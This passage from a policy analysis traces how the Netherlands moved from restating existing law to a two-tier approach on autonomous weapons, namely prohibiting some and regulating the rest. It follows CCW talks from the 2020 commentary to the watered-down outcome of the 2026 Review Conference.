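The six points in Kārkliņš's paper left all three disputes open: whether control should be exercised in planning or over each attack, who answers for unlawful deaths, and whether the talks should end in a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Commonalities* (2020) welcomed the effort and said the exercise had made that week's discussions more substantive, but repeated that the principles were not an end in themselves.

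The Dutch passages that Minor cites relate most directly to his call for further work on human involvement. Most of his other points are consistent with Dutch statements and practice elsewhere. In 2019 the Government of the Netherlands told the GGE that international law "fully applies" to autonomous weapons, and Dutch targeting procedures and weapon reviews are the kind of national measures he had in mind. The defence ministry had presented no separate test for the technology, so Dutch practice fits less closely with his request that reviews pay particular attention to it.

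Kārkliņš may not have seen the Dutch commentary before he wrote his paper. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, dates the paper 1 September, while Reaching Critical Will dates it 15 September. If the earlier date is right, a Dutch submission made in September probably came too late for him to use, and his list is not evidence of what the Dutch commentary contained.

Minor, who read the commentaries for Article 36, wanted a treaty that would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, and regulate the rest. She placed the Dutch link between understanding a weapon and complying with the law under the second prohibition. She reasoned that if users must understand a weapon to use it lawfully, states should ban weapons too complex for anyone to understand sufficiently. She placed the other two Dutch passages she cited, on varying levels of control and on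 keeping force close to a legal judgement, under the rules for weapons that would remain legal. She did not cite the Netherlands on the targeting of people.

The Dutch government could have accepted much of this reasoning without wanting her treaty. It already regarded fully autonomous weapons as unlawful. In 2020 it disagreed with Article 36 about how many weapons were fully autonomous and whether states needed new rules to prohibit them. It later changed its position on the need for new rules.

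## From the 2020 commentary to prohibition and regulation

The Dutch government changed its position in June 2022, when it told parliament that it would support an international ban on fully autonomous weapons and more specific rules for other autonomous weapons. By May 2023, its diplomats were calling this combination the "two-tier approach".

### How the two tiers work

In *Opening statement 2nd session of the GGE LAWS 2023, Geneva*, Robert in den Bosch (2023), the Dutch disarmament ambassador, told the GGE that states should explicitly prohibit any system whose autonomous functions make it impossible to use in accordance with international law, and IHL in particular. He said that weapons that can be used lawfully remain legal, but that states need additional rules to maintain human judgement and control over them.

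The ban would probably not cover the radar-hunting munition from the earlier example, because a commander could lawfully use it over an empty desert. The rules for permitted weapons would then determine whether the commander could launch it near a town, perhaps only with a twenty-minute limit. The ban might cover a version whose software could add new kinds of target during flight, because no commander could tell in advance what it would hit.

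The Netherlands' *Submission in accordance with resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons systems*, sent to the UN in April 2024, argued that a treaty should specify which types of weapon the prohibition covers, even though using such a weapon would already break the law. It said this would allow states to implement and enforce the prohibition effectively.

Tying the ban to existing law also keeps it fairly narrow. A weapon that attacks enemy soldiers in an area without civilians might comply with IHL and so remain legal, whereas Minor wanted to prohibit every autonomous weapon that targets people.

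### How close the commentary came

In September 2020 the Netherlands had ideas that could support both tiers, but as far as Minor's citations show, it had not combined them into a proposal. Its only support for the first tier, prohibition, was the link between understanding a weapon and using it lawfully. A government could accept that link without wanting a ban, and respond with better training or by not buying a particular weapon.

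The commentary came closer to the second tier, since it accepted varying levels of control and perhaps also implied limits on time and area.

The Dutch government later gave its own account of where it had stood. Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), in *Letter of 17 June 2022 to the House of Representatives*, sorted the countries in the debate into four groups:

1. Some thought existing international law adequate and wanted no further measures.
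2. Some wanted to clarify existing law but were not yet willing to endorse a ban or positive obligations.
3. Some wanted prohibitions, for example on fully autonomous weapons, and positive obligations for the weapons that remained legal.
4. Some wanted to ban a large number of autonomous weapons and impose far-reaching obligations on the rest.

The ministers of foreign affairs and defence wrote that the Netherlands had belonged to the second group "for a long time". That description fits 2020 well but is slightly overstated for 2019, when Dutch diplomats said that existing law was sufficient. After the GGE resumed its meetings in hybrid form, the government told the Tweede Kamer that the GGE was using the Guiding Principles to expand and further clarify the existing operational and normative frameworks.

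The commentary therefore falls between a restatement of existing law and an early two-tier proposal, probably closer to the restatement. The Netherlands already considered fully autonomous weapons unlawful and was starting to explain what lawful use of other weapons required. It had not yet decided that either point needed a new treaty.

Dutch policy was already under review when the commentary appeared, which may explain some of the caution. On 30 June 2020, about two months earlier, the government had asked the AIV and CAVV to update their 2015 advice. Its nine questions covered the relevant concepts, military strategy and possible arms control initiatives.

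### The advisers call for a ban

The two bodies delivered their new report in December 2021, shortly before the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference. Some states had moved faster. According to *Areas of Alignment* (2021), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), some treaty proposals were stronger and more specific by June 2021 than those of September 2020. Its examples are one paper by Brazil, Chile and Mexico and another by Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay.

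The AIV and CAVV now advised the government to pursue a ban on fully autonomous weapons and regulation of "semi-autonomous" ones. They described the call for a ban as the most important difference from their 2015 report, and attributed the change to the rapid growth in investment and military activity since then. They had wanted a non-binding interpretative guide in 2015, but now proposed a protocol to the CCW that would expressly prohibit developing and using fully autonomous weapons, and suggested that a protocol could also regulate semi-autonomous ones.

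Their view of the underlying law had changed much less. They still thought that IHL already ruled out fully autonomous weapons, and that regulation would mainly make existing rules more specific. But they found the Guiding Principles, which the Netherlands had been interpreting a year earlier, "not concrete enough" for that purpose.

The advisers also wanted human control at every stage from design and procurement to deployment. They wanted the people who decide to use a weapon to have at least a minimum understanding of the information it processes and of the context. The commentary had already linked understanding to lawful use, but the advisers made such understanding part of a proposed system of regulation.

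The meaning of "fully autonomous" became less clear. In 2015 the term covered only a machine that ran the whole targeting process, including the choice of military objective. The 2021 summary defines such weapons as selecting and engaging specific targets "without human involvement". Elsewhere it describes systems that learn their own rules and attack without human involvement or any possibility of intervention. The Harpy, which operators cannot recall after launch, could arguably meet the first description, but it does not learn its own rules. If planning counts as human involvement, the Harpy meets neither description. A ban based on these descriptions could cover weapons that the government had accepted since 2016, or almost no existing weapons.

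### What the government accepted in 2022

Hoekstra and Ollongren adopted the recommendation for a ban "in full" and agreed to work for more specific rules on other autonomous weapons. They were more selective about the details:

| Advice | Government's answer | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue a ban on fully autonomous weapons | Accepted | The definition must be precise, and the states developing such weapons should join |
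| Use meaningful human control as the basis for regulating other autonomous weapons | Accepted, but without a fixed definition | The necessary control depends mainly on the operational context |
| Press states to put weapon reviews into national legislation | Refused as a requirement | States should choose how to meet the duty, without unnecessary obstacles |
| Require states to publish their reviews | Refused | State security and commercial confidentiality |
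| Give the Dutch Advisory Commission a role coordinating talks with business and researchers | Refused | It would obscure the commission's legal task |
| Consider strict state responsibility, which does not depend on fault | Left for further study | Existing international law does not provide for it here |

The ministers' conditions for the ban show how difficult it would be to write. They did not want it to cover the Goalkeeper or the Patriot, which they considered vital to national security. Neither was an autonomous weapon under the advisers' 2015 definition. But the CCW had no agreed definition, and a broader one might include them, while one that was too narrow would leave the ban with no practical effect.

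They also wanted the defence ministry to be able to research fully autonomous weapons that an adversary might use. That is hard to reconcile with accepting the advice in full, because the AIV and CAVV had proposed banning development as well as use. Building a prototype to learn how to defeat it involves some of the same work as building one to deploy. The letter does not specify where research would end and prohibited development would begin.

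The ministers were more definite about the rules for permitted weapons than earlier Dutch policy had been. They called the advisers' criteria, which included the type of target, the duration of use and the geographical scope, "a good basis for regulation". In 2015 the advisers had left such limits to the commander, and in 2020 Minor found only a possible hint of them in the commentary. The government was now willing to base international rules on them, though it insisted, as in 2020, that the degree of control should vary with the situation.

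In 2015 the advisers had preferred the term "control" to "judgement", but Hoekstra and Ollongren treated human control as a means of retaining human judgement, and said that preserving this judgement was the main objective of the ban. They reasoned that IHL places the duties of distinction, precautions and proportionality on the people who plan, authorise or carry out an attack. They continued to use the term "meaningful human control", but noted that states did not agree on its meaning.

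The ministers still preferred the CCW. Some states and campaigners wanted to move the talks to another forum, as states had done for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The ministers replied that the CCW included all the relevant actors, and doubted that a treaty without the major military powers would be effective. They recognised that consensus made progress difficult, but thought recent years had shown that progress was possible.

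### From a general ban to categories of weapon

In September 2020 the Netherlands disputed the call to begin treaty negotiations. The 2022 letter mentioned a protocol as one possible form for the new rules. In May 2023, in den Bosch went further and told the GGE that the Netherlands "supports a legally binding document". But he acknowledged that some states might not be ready, and he backed the chair's more modest proposal that the GGE continue its work and develop a single set of measures.

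He also used the phrase "human judgement and control" rather than choosing between the two words. He thought broad consensus was emerging on this standard and on the two tiers, and wanted the group's report to mention both explicitly.

The Netherlands' April 2024 submission gives the most detailed version of the policy. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select a target and apply force to it without human intervention after activation. A weapon still counts if the remaining human input is nominal, such as someone pressing a button without assessing anything. The definition drops the advisers' 2015 condition that nobody can stop the attack, so it can include a supervised air-defence gun in automatic mode. This matters less than it would under a simple ban on autonomous weapons, because the definition does not determine whether a weapon is lawful.

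The government then divided these weapons according to whether they can, without human approval, change the task, assignment or goal they were given, including the applicable rules of engagement (the orders on when and how the military may use force). It called weapons with that ability inherently unpredictable and said they would operate outside a responsible chain of command, which is also a concern in Guiding Principle (d).

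Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy radars and sets a rule that it must not fire within 500 metres of a building. If the drone attacks a radar beyond that distance, it has selected a target but kept to its task. If it finds no radars and switches to communications vehicles, or reduces the distance to 100 metres because the mission is failing, it has changed its task or its rules. The commander approved neither change and could not have assessed the danger to civilians.

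This category resembles the AIV and CAVV's 2015 concept of a machine that formulates its own military objective, but a weapon can fall within it without running the whole targeting process. It is also easier to identify than the 2021 category of weapons without human involvement. The submission uses neither the term "fully autonomous" nor "meaningful human control".

The Netherlands suggested three categories that a treaty could prohibit:

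- weapons designed to apply force against civilians or civilian objects;
- weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering;
- weapons designed so that a person cannot reasonably predict and control their effects in the circumstances of their use.

The first two restate established rules of IHL. The third adds most to the 2020 position because it makes the commentary's link between understanding and lawful use a possible ground for prohibition. Weapons that can change their own task are an example. But the government wrote only that such systems "could potentially be subject to a future prohibition", which is weaker than its statement that states must explicitly prohibit weapons incapable of lawful use.

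The third category also blurs the boundary between the tiers. A weapon may have predictable effects in a desert and unpredictable ones in a city. If the circumstances matter, it is unclear whether a treaty should ban the weapon altogether or ban only its use in cities, which would regulate it as a permitted weapon.

For permitted weapons, the government listed possible measures: limits on the type and number of targets and on time and area, human awareness of the situation in the area, an intuitive interface, testing, legal reviews and training. It proposed no minimum that would apply to every weapon. The choice of measures would depend on the weapon, its user and the environment, much as under Guiding Principle (c). Dutch policy now identified the means of control far more clearly than in 2020, but it did not specify how much control was enough.

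The Netherlands still preferred to work through the CCW, ideally with a new protocol. In a working paper that November, the Netherlands (2024) described the GGE as "a concrete path" towards a shared understanding and possible regulation. In *UNGA 1C80*, its autumn 2025 statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the Netherlands called for "clear and technology-agnostic measures" where the current legal framework does not suffice, though six years earlier it had considered the framework sufficient.

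### The Dutch chair and the 2026 outcome

In den Bosch has chaired the GGE since 2024, according to the Netherlands' *Report on 33rd IC Resolution 1* (2024). The Netherlands said in its 2025 statement that the group's mandate was to "consider and formulate", by consensus, elements of a possible instrument. His government wanted that instrument to be legally binding, but the mandate did not specify whether it should be.

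He began by collecting answers to a set of guiding questions. At the first session, on 4–8 March 2024, delegates discussed summaries of the replies shown on a screen, according to the Netherlands' *GGE LAWS Briefing UN Disarmament Commission*. The group later worked from a draft known as the rolling text, which he revised as the talks went on. It combined a working description of the weapons with prohibitions and measures to preserve human judgement and control. That structure resembles Dutch policy, but in den Bosch had described prohibitions and such measures as emerging common ground before he became chair. His task was to find wording that every delegation could accept, so the draft is poor evidence of what the Netherlands wanted.

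In September 2026 the group adopted a report that Løvold (2026) called "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold writes for a Lex International newsletter and plainly favours a treaty, but he gives a detailed account of how the wording changed at the Review Conference that followed.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. During the week, a clear majority nevertheless supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. Løvold does not list the supporters, but the Netherlands had requested a binding CCW protocol in 2024.

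By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which usually means that delegations have not agreed. One suggested alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", the wording of the GGE's existing mandate. Supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions. "Protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed by 3.30.

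The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. It dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions", which mattered particularly for Dutch policy because they would have committed the talks to something close to the two tiers. States can still include both in a future instrument, but they have no agreed instruction to do so.

Accounts differ over who was responsible for the failure to start formal negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes it to Russia. Løvold blames the United States as well, for helping to weaken the text in September and again in November, although he says the final objections came from Russia.

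The CCW's 128 countries will continue the talks until 2028, according to Stanciuc. Løvold argues that states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. The Netherlands had argued for staying in the CCW because the major military powers were part of it. In November 2026, one of those powers used the consensus rule to block negotiations on the protocol that most participants wanted.
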